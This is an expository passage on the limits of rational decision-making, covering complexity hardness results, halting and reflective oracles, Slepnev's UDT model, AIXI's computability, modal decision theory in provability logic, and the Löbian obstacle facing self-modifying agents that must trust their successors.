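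Liu proves that, if P differs from PP, no polynomial-time program can always make the best choice unless one action is best in every state. PP includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a logical formula. Liu constructs a process with two possible signals, where the better action after one of them depends on the answer to that problem.

Accepting an approximate answer helps little. Suppose approving a safe drug is worth 4, approving an unsafe one is worth 1, and rejecting either is worth 2. A regulator who ignores the trial and always rejects gets at least half the best payoff in every state. If P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time program can guarantee more than half of the best payoff after every signal.

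The regulator could instead aim for a good average over all signals. If half of all drugs are safe, approving every drug earns 2.5 on average, or 83% of the 3 that a fully informed regulator would earn. Liu shows that no polynomial-time program can guarantee a higher share of the best achievable average for every process. The result assumes that problems in a class called SZK are hard, and several cryptographic systems rely on the same assumption.

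The average is easier to improve when there are few possible signals. The regulator can simulate the trial many times for safe drugs and for unsafe ones, count how often each result occurs, and choose accordingly. If the number of signals is at most polynomial in the length of the process's description, this method reaches any chosen share below 100% with high probability. So if a good average is enough, a designer can make decisions easier by limiting the number of categories a report can use.

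### Do worst cases matter?

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on every problem of a given kind, but the hard problems may be rare. Camara's *Tractable Choice* (2023) answers this objection with the example of a program that takes one minute on 99% of inputs and a year on the rest. A decision-maker could stop it after a minute and pick something else, which would be quick every time and optimal 99% of the time. Camara argues that this procedure is tractable but not rational by the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. He therefore thinks the objection should lead to a more flexible definition of rationality.

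This defends the theorem, but it also means that a designer who is satisfied with 99% has no reason to give up because of a worst-case result. Liu also accepts that many signals may be easy to interpret, and suggests studying how often hard ones occur in realistic settings.

Hardness results also imply little about problems of a fixed size. A program that takes 1.1ⁿ steps needs about 14,000 when n is 100, while one that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10²⁰, even though only the second runs in polynomial time. Camara notes that a program can store the best choice from each menu in any finite set. His results restrict how an agent's choices vary across all menus, so they cannot show that any particular choice is too hard.

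For practical purposes, tests on realistic problems are better evidence. The commercial program's failure on the imperfect-recall problems suggests that they are hard even outside contrived cases, although the 61 examples, which researchers generated for a benchmark, may not be typical. Bossaerts reports that complexity theory can also identify which instances of a problem are harder, and that human effort and performance seem to follow the same pattern.

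Typical cases are a poor guide when someone else chooses the problem. Liu's results imply that every fast program badly interprets the signals from some process. A company that designs its own disclosures might look for such a process. Liu leaves open whether a sender could make a signal harder to interpret by changing the description of the process without changing how informative the signal is.

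## What changes when a procedure can consult an oracle?

No program can make every decision correctly, however long it runs. Suppose someone shows an agent the text of a program and pays $1 for a correct answer to whether that program ever halts. A perfectly rational agent would answer every such question correctly, which would make it a halting oracle, and no program can be one. In this sense, perfect rationality requires hypercomputation, the ability to compute things that no Turing machine can.

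The argument needs the agent to be ready for every program, because for any single question, either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is right. The argument also treats ignorance of a mathematical fact as a failure of rationality. Bounded optimality does not require this assumption, but classical theory makes it, as Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles*. A classical agent may not know which possible world it is in, but it can deduce exactly what each action would lead to in any given world.

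An ordinary program can still approach the right answers. It can run the given program for N steps, answer "yes" if the program has halted and "no" otherwise, then repeat with a larger N. Its answer changes at most once, from "no" to "yes", and ends up correct. But while the answer is "no", there is no general way to tell whether it is final. A function is limit-computable if some program makes successive guesses that converge to its value. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) compares such a program to an anytime algorithm that does not reveal how good its current answer is.

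### The $5 and the $10

Oracles also matter to agents that reason about their own source code. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and uses PA to prove what each choice would earn. Its program is deterministic, so it will take one particular note, and taking the other is logically impossible. In classical logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. So if PA proves that the agent will not take the $10, it also proves that taking the $10 would earn nothing and that taking it would earn a million dollars.

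A proof of this kind can cause the agent to take the $5. Let Q be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Suppose the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of Q, and the $10 otherwise. PA can prove that if Q is provable, the agent takes the $5. Then both halves of Q are true, the first because the agent gets $5 and the second because it does not take the $10. So PA proves "if Q is provable, then Q". By Löb's theorem, PA then proves Q, so the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

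Researchers call this a spurious proof. Everything in it is true, but it would work equally well if the second note were worth $1,000. An ordinary program can't search all possible proofs, so it has to limit their length, and this agent still fails if the limit is high enough. A program that stops as soon as it has found a payoff for each action may reach a spurious proof before the genuine one.

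### UDT with a halting oracle

Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov found a way to block spurious proofs, and Slepnev published it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). In their model, the universe is a program U and the agent is a subprogram A inside it. Both can call a halting oracle, and A has the source code of U and of itself. For Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to predict its choice and fill the closed box, then runs A again to get the actual choice and calculate the payoff.

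The agent reasons in a formal system S, such as PA, and uses the oracle to find out whether S proves a given statement. It follows three steps:

1. If S proves that A will not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "if A takes a, then U pays u". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

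Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe". If S proved that A would not take an action, A would take it, and S would have proved something false. This can't happen if S is sound, meaning that S proves only true statements, so A never has to carry out the step. In the $5 and $10 problem, a sound S therefore can't prove that A will leave the $10.

Two lemmas show that A takes one box. The first is that S proves one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. This follows from the code of U alone, since U uses the same output of A to fill the box and to calculate the payoff.

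The second lemma is that S proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing pays $42. One-boxing can't pay both $42 and its true payoff, so S would prove that A does not one-box. A's first step would then make it one-box, so S would be unsound. If S is sound, then, A finds only the two true payoffs and picks the larger.

S can't prove the second lemma itself. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that S fails to prove some statement also proves that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S can't prove its own consistency. If S is PA, the argument needs a stronger system, such as ZFC.

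The agent asks the oracle only whether an ordinary program that lists the proofs of S would ever reach a certain statement. The oracle therefore doesn't have to answer halting questions about programs that call it, which a halting oracle can't do in general. The statement may mention the oracle, but S needs very few assumptions about it. For the proof of one-boxing, it seems enough to assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

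### What the oracle adds

The agent in an earlier version of the model searched for proofs up to a fixed length, which was set in its code and did not follow from the decision problem. With the oracle, A needs no such limit because it can find out whether a proof of any length exists. The oracle also makes it possible to define optimality relative to S. Under this definition, A takes an action if S proves that it is optimal. A stronger system may settle problems that a weaker one can't.

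A program that always takes one box would do just as well in Newcomb's problem, but A's code also works in many other universes. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A cooperates with an identical copy of itself, since S can prove that the two will act alike. Nobody has to tell A where its copies are. If someone rewrites U in an obscure form, A makes the same choice as long as S can prove the two versions equivalent.

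Searching outcomes from best to worst can also protect an agent against spurious proofs, without the rule about playing chicken. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes an agent that goes through the possible outcomes in this order and takes the first action that PA proves to lead to the current outcome. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, it would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take this action, which is impossible if PA is sound, or another one that PA also proves to lead to the best outcome. A spurious proof therefore can't make it choose a worse outcome. Soares and Fallenstein call this agent's need for an oracle "forgivable" in a definition of the best action that nobody intends to run.

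The method loses this protection when it evaluates a different program. Suppose a program can choose "high", "medium" or "low", and always chooses "low". PA proves that the program does not choose "medium", and therefore also proves that if the program chooses "medium", it gets the best outcome. If the method checks "medium" before "high", it wrongly recommends "medium".

### Where the halting-oracle model fails

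The agent gives up if S can't prove a payoff for each action. This often happens in games between players with different programs or different payoffs, because the opponent's move may depend on what S can prove about A, and S can't prove that a statement is unprovable in S. Slepnev wrote in the discussion below his post that he had no good solution beyond the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. He argued that A would break down against an opponent who cooperates if S proves that both players make the same move. A reader found a mistake in the argument, so the outcome of that game remained open.

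Another reader suggested that the agent assign a payoff of 0 to any action without a provable payoff. Slepnev accepted that this would run but was reluctant to call the result optimal. An action whose payoff is unprovable may be the best one available.

The third step also requires A to compare payoffs. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a reply to Slepnev, points out that the comparison can fail if payoffs are real numbers. A fraction has a standard written form, but two different descriptions can refer to the same real number, and which of two described numbers is larger may depend on what A does. A halting oracle can compare any two numbers whose digits an ordinary program can produce. But U calls the oracle, so an ordinary program may not be able to produce the digits of its payoffs.

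The reply proposes an agent A without an oracle. A spends t steps listing proofs of statements of the form "if A takes a, then U pays at least u", where u is a rational number. It then takes the action with the highest u it has found. If t is large enough for A to find the proof that one-boxing pays at least $1,000,000, the highest u is at least that large, and soundness guarantees that A receives at least u. Only one-boxing can pay that much in Newcomb's problem, so A one-boxes.

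This agent needs neither an oracle nor the rule about playing chicken, and it also takes the $10 note if t is large enough. It searches for lower bounds on payoffs and takes the action with the highest bound, so a spurious bound can only make an action look better. The agent would then take that action, and the bound would have to be true. However, the agent again depends on an arbitrary limit, which the halting oracle was meant to remove.

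### Oracles that answer questions about their own users

In matching pennies, a halting oracle doesn't let both players predict each other. If each player simulates the other, neither simulation ends. A halting oracle lets a player predict ordinary programs, but the opponent's program also uses the oracle. Giving both players a second-level oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that use an ordinary halting oracle, leads to the same problem.

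Fallenstein and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that use the same oracle. A query consists of a machine M and a fraction p, and asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The machine may toss coins and call the oracle. If M always halts and returns 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
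- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities.

The third rule prevents the kind of contradiction that Turing used against the halting program H. Suppose a machine asks the oracle whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, it would be wrong, because the machine would always return 0. If it always answered 0, it would also be wrong, because the machine would always return 1. But if the oracle answers 1 with probability 1/2, the machine also returns 1 with probability 1/2, which is exactly the threshold at which the oracle may randomise. If the threshold were 0.3, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that the machine returned 1 with probability 0.3.

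The proof that such an oracle exists uses a fixed-point theorem. Any assignment of answer probabilities to all queries determines how often each machine returns 1, and these frequencies determine which answers the rules allow. The theorem guarantees that at least one assignment produces frequencies under which the rules allow that same assignment.

An agent can make a decision with a single query. Let U₁ and U₀ be the expected utilities of actions 1 and 0, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine E that returns 1 with probability

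(U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2

The probability that E returns 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. For example, if U₀ is 0.8 and U₁ is 0.6, E returns 1 with probability 0.4, so the agent takes action 0. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random.

When several such agents play a game, their action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, suppose the player who wants the coins to match shows heads more than half the time. The oracle would then make the opponent always show tails, which would make the first player always show tails, a contradiction. Favouring tails leads to a similar contradiction, so the oracle has to give each possible answer to both players'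 queries with probability 1/2. All the randomness in the players' choices comes from the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds for every game with finitely many players and actions and rational payoffs. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. The oracle therefore determines which equilibrium they play. For example, if two approaching drivers each want to keep to the same side as the other, one reflective oracle makes both keep left and another makes both keep right.

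These agents follow CDT, so two copies of such an agent defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas two copies of Slepnev's agent cooperate. The difference comes from how the models define an action's consequences, and giving either agent a more powerful oracle would not remove it.

### How uncomputable is AIXI?

AIXI, which weighs every computable environment, is not computable itself. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks functions by the oracles needed to compute them, to measure how far AIXI is from being computable. A program with a halting oracle can compute exactly the limit-computable functions. Each higher level requires a halting oracle for the machines at the level below.

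Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit-computable, so no ordinary program can make guesses that converge to its choices. But for any ε above zero, a limit-computable version of AIXI achieves an expected reward within ε of the best possible.

A small tolerance makes such a difference partly because of ties. Suppose a program estimates the values of two actions ever more accurately. If the values are equal, which estimate is higher may keep changing, so the program's choice never settles. If it switches only when the other action looks better by more than ε, it will eventually stop switching, because the estimates will move too little to justify it.

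*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable agent that explores enough that its average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero.

### Beliefs that include equally powerful players

AIXI is uncomputable, so the environments it considers do not include a world that contains a second AIXI. Bayesian players in general face the same difficulty. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this condition a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face.

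Small classes with this property are easy to find. One example, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a set round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about the opponent's set round, some strategy in the class is a best response. If the class also includes tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response can fall outside it. A Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the opponents it considers.

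Leike and colleagues solve the problem by using the class of all strategies that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute. This class includes every computable strategy. A player can use the oracle to compute its overall prediction, averaged over the whole class, and can then find the best response to that prediction with queries like the one about E. Players can therefore consider opponents as powerful as themselves.

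They also show that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their program assigns approximate answers to the first k queries, runs each machine in those queries for k steps, and checks whether the answers contradict the results. If they don't, it extends the list and makes the answers more precise. If no extension works, it changes an earlier answer. Because there are finitely many options at each stage, every answer eventually settles.

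No single program can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. If one could, a machine could use it to calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer to a question about that machine, and then do the opposite. The calculation would involve no randomness, so randomising the oracle's answer would not avoid the contradiction.

### Does play converge?

Bayesian players who know neither the game nor each other's strategies can fail to reach an equilibrium even though they have a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads. Each is nearly certain that any deviation would bring zero reward forever, so neither tries one and learns that this is false. The first player wins two thirds of the rounds, although the second could win every round by showing the opposite of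 the first player's next move.

Thompson sampling prevents this by adding exploration. The player draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In any computable game, if every player does this, the probability that each is within ε of a best response approaches 1. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that this does not guarantee cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, since constant defection is also an equilibrium.

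The 2016 paper also claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's own result for Bayesian players in a known game follows immediately. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) found that it had neither constructed the necessary class of strategies nor proved the claim. They do both, and show that the result holds without the 2016 paper's assumption that the players know the others are Bayesian. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers.

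Earlier theorems had suggested that such a result was impossible. John Nachbar's theorem assumes, roughly, that for every randomised strategy in the class there is a deterministic one whose move the randomised strategy makes with at least some fixed probability in every round. The new class does not meet this condition, because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the move of the t-th machine in a list and plays the opposite. If that machine is deterministic, the strategy never matches its move in that round.

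Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result by adding a small random real number to each payoff. In matching pennies, the two actions then almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomise and can't settle into an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes, and that the oracle can make the values exactly equal. Their theorem covers any payoffs a program can calculate, but a program can almost never calculate a number drawn at random from a continuous range.

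### What carries over to computable agents

Limit-computability is a weak guarantee for an agent with a deadline. No program can calculate in general how long the guesses about halting will take to settle, because such a program could solve the halting problem. Similarly, a program that could calculate how long to run the approximation of a reflective oracle to reach any desired accuracy could compute the oracle to that accuracy, but no reflective oracle is computable. A limit-computable strategy may therefore play badly for longer than any real machine will run, and the theorems don't show that it scores well under Russell and Subramanian's standard.

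Some one-shot problems don't need the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if n queries lead only to one another, and each machine calls the oracle at most B times, the right answers correspond to a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players. For ten queries with at most three calls each, the game has 70 players, each with two actions. A program can approximate this equilibrium, though it may take a long time.

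The assumption that all players share one reflective oracle is harder to remove. Wyeth and colleagues call it critical and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. In the driving example, two computable drivers might approximate different oracles, one under which both keep left and another under which both keep right. The drivers would then collide, even though each acted correctly according to its own oracle.

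## What can a stronger proof system achieve, and what can it not?

Even with a halting oracle, Slepnev's agent can miss the best action if Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove what that action leads to. A stronger proof system might let the agent choose better. To find out when it does, researchers rewrote the agent in provability logic, a small formal language for statements about what PA can prove.

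### The logic of "PA proves"

Provability logic, or GL (after Gödel and Löb), adds the box □ to the ordinary logic of "not", "and" and "if". The box means "PA proves". If ⊥ stands for a contradiction, then □⊥ states that PA is inconsistent, ¬□⊥ states that it is consistent, and □□⊥ states that PA proves its own inconsistency. Löb's theorem becomes the axiom

□(□A → A) → □A

The logician Robert Solovay proved that the theorems of GL are exactly the general principles about provability that this language can express and PA can prove. Kogure and Kurahashi (2025) state in *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* that the same holds for systems stronger than PA, provided they prove no false statements of a certain simple kind.

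GL suits the study of agents because it can handle circular definitions. An agent's action may depend on what PA proves about the environment, while the environment depends on the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin with the theorem that if a sentence refers to itself only inside boxes, its definition has a solution, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For example, a sentence p that is equivalent to ¬□p ("PA does not prove p") is also equivalent to ¬□⊥. *A primer on provability logic* adds that a program can find the solution, even for several sentences that refer to one another.

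A program can also calculate whether the solution is true. Every formula without variables is equivalent to a combination of □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥ and so on, and all of these are false because PA proves only true statements. So within GL, a program without a halting oracle can calculate what an agent with one would do. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues used GL in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) to design players that cooperate after proving things about each other's programs, and two of them wrote software that calculates how any two such players will act. The calculation may take too much time for long formulas, since deciding whether a formula is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete.

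### Decision problems written as formulas

In 2014, Benja Fallenstein used GL to define decision problems and decision theories precisely. A modal decision problem is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, with blanks for the agent's actions. Newcomb's problem becomes "the agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box" and "the agent gets $1,000 if it takes both". The other two outcomes never occur, because the prediction always matches the choice.

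A modal decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each action, with blanks for the outcomes. The blanks may appear only inside boxes, which stand for provability, so the agent can prove things about the environment but can't run it. The environment is allowed to run the agent, and if the agent also ran the environment, neither would ever finish. The fixed-point theorem guarantees a definite action and a definite outcome when a theory and a problem are plugged into each other.

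Modal UDT puts Slepnev's agent in this form, but it searches the outcomes from best to worst instead of playing chicken with the universe. For each outcome, it checks the actions in a fixed order for a proof of "if I take this action, this outcome occurs", and it takes the action in the first proof it finds. If it finds none, it takes a default action.

Fallenstein calls a problem provably extensional, or provably fair, if GL proves that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. This is always true if the agent's actions appear only outside boxes, meaning the environment runs the agent but does not look for proofs about it.

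An environment that looks for proofs can be unfair. Suppose one agent always takes one box, and another takes one box if PA is consistent and both boxes otherwise. PA is consistent, so both agents take one box, but PA can prove this only about the first agent. A predictor that fills the closed box only if it finds a PA proof that the agent takes one box would give the two agents different payoffs for the same action.

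### A fair problem that defeats any given theory

Fallenstein proved that for every modal decision theory T, there is a provably fair problem in which T gets only the second-best outcome, while a very simple rival gets the best. The theorem formalizes an informal description by a LessWrong contributor called drnickbone, and it generalizes Yudkowsky and Soares's game against a stored copy of one agent.

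Suppose there are two doors, left and right. Anyone who picks the door T would pick in this same problem gets $100, and anyone who picks the other door gets $200. T can only pick the door T would pick, so it gets $100.

The rules seem circular because T's choice depends on a problem that contains T's choice. Fallenstein's construction handles this in two steps. In the first, T plays against itself. The two choices always match, so the prize is always $100, and the fixed-point theorem gives a formula B that describes which door T picks. The second step writes B into the rules and lets any agent play against it. When T plays, it faces the first situation again and acts as B describes. The player's own action appears only outside boxes, so the problem is provably fair.

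Here is how modal UDT loses, if it checks left before right:

1. It asks whether PA proves "if I go left, I get $200". PA can prove that the agent matches B and gets $100, so it could prove this statement only by proving that the agent does not go left. The agent would then go left, and PA would have proved something false. So there is no such proof.
2. It asks the same about going right, and there is no proof for the same reason.
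3. It asks whether PA proves "if I go left, I get $100". PA does, so the agent goes left.

A program that always goes right gets $200. Modal UDT can't determine this because PA can't prove that B describes going left. If PA could, it would also prove that the agent does not go right, which would give a spurious proof of "if I go right, I get $200". The agent would then go right at step 2, and PA would again have proved something false.

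Randomising doesn't remove the difficulty. In drnickbone's version for agents that randomise, the best prize goes to whoever picks the option that T is least likely to pick. With ten options, T has at most a 10% chance of winning it.

### Does the rival only win by thinking longer?

A commenter on Fallenstein's post argues that results like this are no reason to prefer the rival's decision theory, because the rival has to think for longer than the agent it beats and the problem is just a calculation slightly too hard for that agent. The commenter compares this to giving one agent ten years to think and another eleven, and proposes a weaker standard: once UDT has learned what a competitor does, it should do at least as well as that competitor in every fair problem.

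Paul Christiano, who helped design the cooperating players, appears to have written the reply, since Fallenstein credits "Paul" with the same idea in a later post, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*.

This is a good answer to a rival that works out B and then picks the other door, but it doesn't quite fit the rival that always goes right, which does no reasoning. That program wins because it happens to suit this problem, and it would lose if the prizes were swapped. This rival also reveals a gap in the informal standard. PA already proves that it goes right, so giving modal UDT that fact adds nothing. The agent also needs to know what the rival receives.

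### Why a true axiom is enough

Fallenstein also proved that for every provably fair modal problem, there is a true axiom φ such that modal UDT gets the best possible outcome if it searches for proofs in PA+φ, the system formed by adding φ to PA. GL can describe this agent without any new symbols, because PA+φ proves a statement S exactly when PA proves "if φ, then S".

The simplest choice of φ is a list of what each action leads to. In the two-door problem, φ is the statement that a program that always goes left gets $100 and one that always goes right gets $200. φ is true, but PA can't prove it. The B in the rules still describes the agent that uses PA alone, so it still stands for going left.

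The first half of the proof shows that PA+φ proves "if I go right, I get $200". If the agent goes right, it takes the same action as the program that always goes right. The problem is provably fair, so PA+φ proves that the agent then gets the same prize as that program, which is $200 according to φ.

The second half shows that the agent does not settle on something worse before it finds this proof. It makes only one earlier check, for a proof of "if I go left, I get $200". If PA+φ proved this, the agent would go left and, because PA+φ proves only true statements, would get $200. But going left pays $100, so no such proof exists and the agent goes right.

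With more actions and outcomes, an earlier proof would have to show either that an action leads to a better outcome than any action really does, or that another action leads to the same best outcome. A system that proves only truths cannot prove the first, and the second still gives the best outcome.

The first half relies on fairness and the second on the truth of φ. A false axiom can make the agent choose badly. For example, if φ instead stated that always going left pays $200, the agent would find a proof at its first check, go left and receive $100.

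Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier proved a more complicated version of the theorem for agents that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

An axiom that lists the payoffs is not very impressive, since it gives the agent the answer. Similarly, when the primality bet has a single known input, a program that has simply memorised the right reply counts as the best one.

### Consistency axioms instead of answers

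Fallenstein's follow-up post proves a stronger version that makes Christiano's standard exact. Suppose φ is a true axiom, and PA+φ can prove which action a rival takes in a provably fair problem and which outcome the rival gets. Then modal UDT with PA+φ does at least as well as the rival. Because the problem is provably fair, PA+φ can also prove "if I take the rival's action, I get the rival's outcome". The agent searches for such proofs from the best outcome down, so it either stops at this one or has already found a proof for an outcome at least as good. Since PA+φ is sound, the statement the agent proves is true.

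This version also covers competitors that do badly. To match one, the agent needs to know only what that competitor does and what payoff it gets, not every possible payoff.

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then noticed that adding a strong enough consistency statement is sufficient, so nobody has to design an axiom for each problem. In GL, PA+1 adds the axiom ¬□⊥. PA+2 adds ¬□□⊥, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, because PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves that PA is inconsistent. In general, PA+n adds ¬□…□⊥, with n boxes.

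According to George Boolos's textbook on provability logic, every GL formula without variables is settled at some level of this hierarchy. The level need not be higher than the number of boxes nested inside one another in the formula. The statement of what each action leads to is such a formula, so for every provably fair modal problem, some PA+n proves that statement, as does every higher level.

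PA+2 is strong enough to solve the two-door problem. The formula B could describe going right only if PA proved that the agent does not go right, because the agent goes right only when it finds a proof at step 2. PA could then also prove that this proof exists, and that an agent who finds it goes right unless PA is inconsistent. PA would therefore prove its own inconsistency. The extra axiom of PA+2 rules this out, so PA+2 proves that B describes going left. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+2 therefore goes right and gets $200 without being told anything about the doors.

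### What no added axiom can do

An agent with PA+2 is itself a modal decision theory, so another two-door problem defeats it. A stronger agent can win that problem, but a further two-door problem defeats the stronger agent, and the same is true at every level.

An agent given every axiom in the hierarchy at once would, by the argument above, do as well as possible in every provably fair problem that GL can express. It would still fail on a problem that refers to its own choice, but GL could not express that problem, because the box refers only to proofs in PA and a single formula can add only finitely many axioms.

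The theorem also doesn't identify which axiom an agent needs. For a problem written in GL, someone can count the nested boxes, but other fair problems have no such guide. Suppose the left door pays $200 if Goldbach's conjecture is true (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) and the right door pays $200 if it is false. A true axiom that settles the conjecture would let the agent win, but nobody knows whether to add the conjecture or its negation. No program can supply, for every arithmetical statement, a true axiom that settles it. If one could, another program could decide every such statement by searching for a proof or disproof from the supplied axiom, and this would solve the halting problem.

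Fairness is also necessary. Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff found two unfair games that no single modal decision theory can win both of. An agent wins the first if PA proves that it goes left, and the second if PA proves that it goes right. A program that always goes left wins the first, and one that always goes right wins the second.

No theory lets the agent win both games. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every proof search would succeed in either game and the agent would do the same thing in both. PA can prove this. If some theory let the agent win both games, PA would also prove that the agent goes left in one and right in the other, and would therefore prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out.

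The result applies to modal UDT with any added axiom that GL can express, so a stronger proof system doesn't help the agent here as it does in fair problems. The positive theorem therefore doesn't cover a predictor that searches for proofs about the agent, or the players that Barasz and colleagues designed, which cooperate only after finding a proof about their opponent.

### Trusting a successor

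An agent may also want to build another agent or change its own program. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that Löb's theorem creates a difficulty for the most obvious design, which they called the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe, meaning that nothing will go wrong at any later step. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule. It can't list the successor's future actions, because they will depend on proofs that neither agent has found yet. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, discuss this kind of reasoning under the name "Vingean reflection". The first agent knows only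 that the successor will have a proof for whatever it does. To approve the successor on that basis, it needs the general principle

□(action b is safe) → action b is safe

for every action b the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only for actions that it already proves to be safe. The agent could check any particular proof that the successor showed it, but it can't promise in advance that all such proofs will be right. The same obstacle arises if the agent simply considers leaving its program unchanged, since the agent that runs tomorrow is also a successor.

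A stronger system can provide this trust. Suppose the first agent uses PA+1 and the successor uses PA. If PA proved that an unsafe action was safe, something would still go wrong at a particular step. In a world that a program can simulate, PA could also prove that this happens, by calculating up to that step. PA would then be inconsistent, but PA+1 has an axiom stating that PA is consistent, so the first agent can trust its successor.

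However, the successor has a weaker proof system than its parent. An agent with PA+2 can build one with PA+1, which can build one with PA, which can trust only something weaker than PA. In the two-door problem above, the agent with PA+2 gets $200, but its grandchild with PA gets $100. An agent may therefore have to choose between building a successor it can't prove safe and building one that makes worse choices.

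However provability is defined, no consistent system can prove "if A is provable, then A" for every sentence A, as long as the system can prove that each of its theorems is provable. To see this, let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ is not provable". If the system proved "if λ is provable, then λ", it would prove that λ is not provable. It would then prove λ, and therefore also that λ is provable, which is a contradiction. Kogure and Kurahashi do describe unusual definitions of provability under which a system can prove a statement of its own consistency.

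### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to start with a stronger system. An agent with PA+100 can have a hundred generations of successors before the system weakens to PA. An agent with every axiom in the hierarchy can build a successor with PA+n for any n, but it has to pick some n, which then drops by one with each generation.

Another possibility is for each system to trust its predecessor instead of its successor. A commenter on *Naturalistic trust among AIs* suggests a line of thesis advisers in which the first asserts only what a fixed system proves, and each later one accepts by axiom whatever the previous one asserted. Each new system is then at least as strong as the last. But this does not, as the commenter recognises, meet the requirement that an agent trust its successors for an unlimited number of generations, because an agent deciding what to build has to judge something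 that comes later.

Fallenstein's method, parametric polymorphism, lets an agent approve an exact copy of itself. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom that if κ is above 0, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose agents act only if the system proves that nothing will go wrong in the next κ steps. By the axiom, a successor that starts one step from now will be safe for κ − 1 steps. If the first step is also safe, all κ steps are safe, so the agent can approve a successor with the same system and the same rule.

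Someone outside the system can see that κ could be any number, so the agents are safe for any number of steps, but the agents can't prove this themselves. The method is also less useful when a goal needs to be achieved only once. Since κ could be 0, an agent can prove that a button will be pressed within κ steps only by pressing it immediately, so it can't leave the task to a successor, even if waiting would be better.

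Too much trust leads to the opposite mistake, the procrastination paradox. An agent wants the button pressed at some point but does not mind when. If it can prove that its successor will ensure this, it leaves the task to the successor. Each successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares discussed both problems at a 2014 conference and presented another partial remedy, model polymorphism.

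People disagree about whether these difficulties matter outside formal logic. The same commenter thinks the obstacle may be a problem with the framework, not a fundamental property of agents that compute. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an exchange with a researcher from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein worked. The researcher denies that the institute's work on the subject assumes advanced systems will resemble theorem provers any more than humans do, and treats logic as a tool for studying the problem. Löb's theorem applies only to agents that require proof. An agent that accepts a successor because it is 99.9% likely to be safe does not need the principle that the theorem rules out, but it still needs some reason for that confidence.

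It is not known whether a UDT agent would choose to keep its own decision theory. The discussion in *In defense of open-minded UDT* mentions no known theorem showing that such an agent would approve successors that also use UDT.

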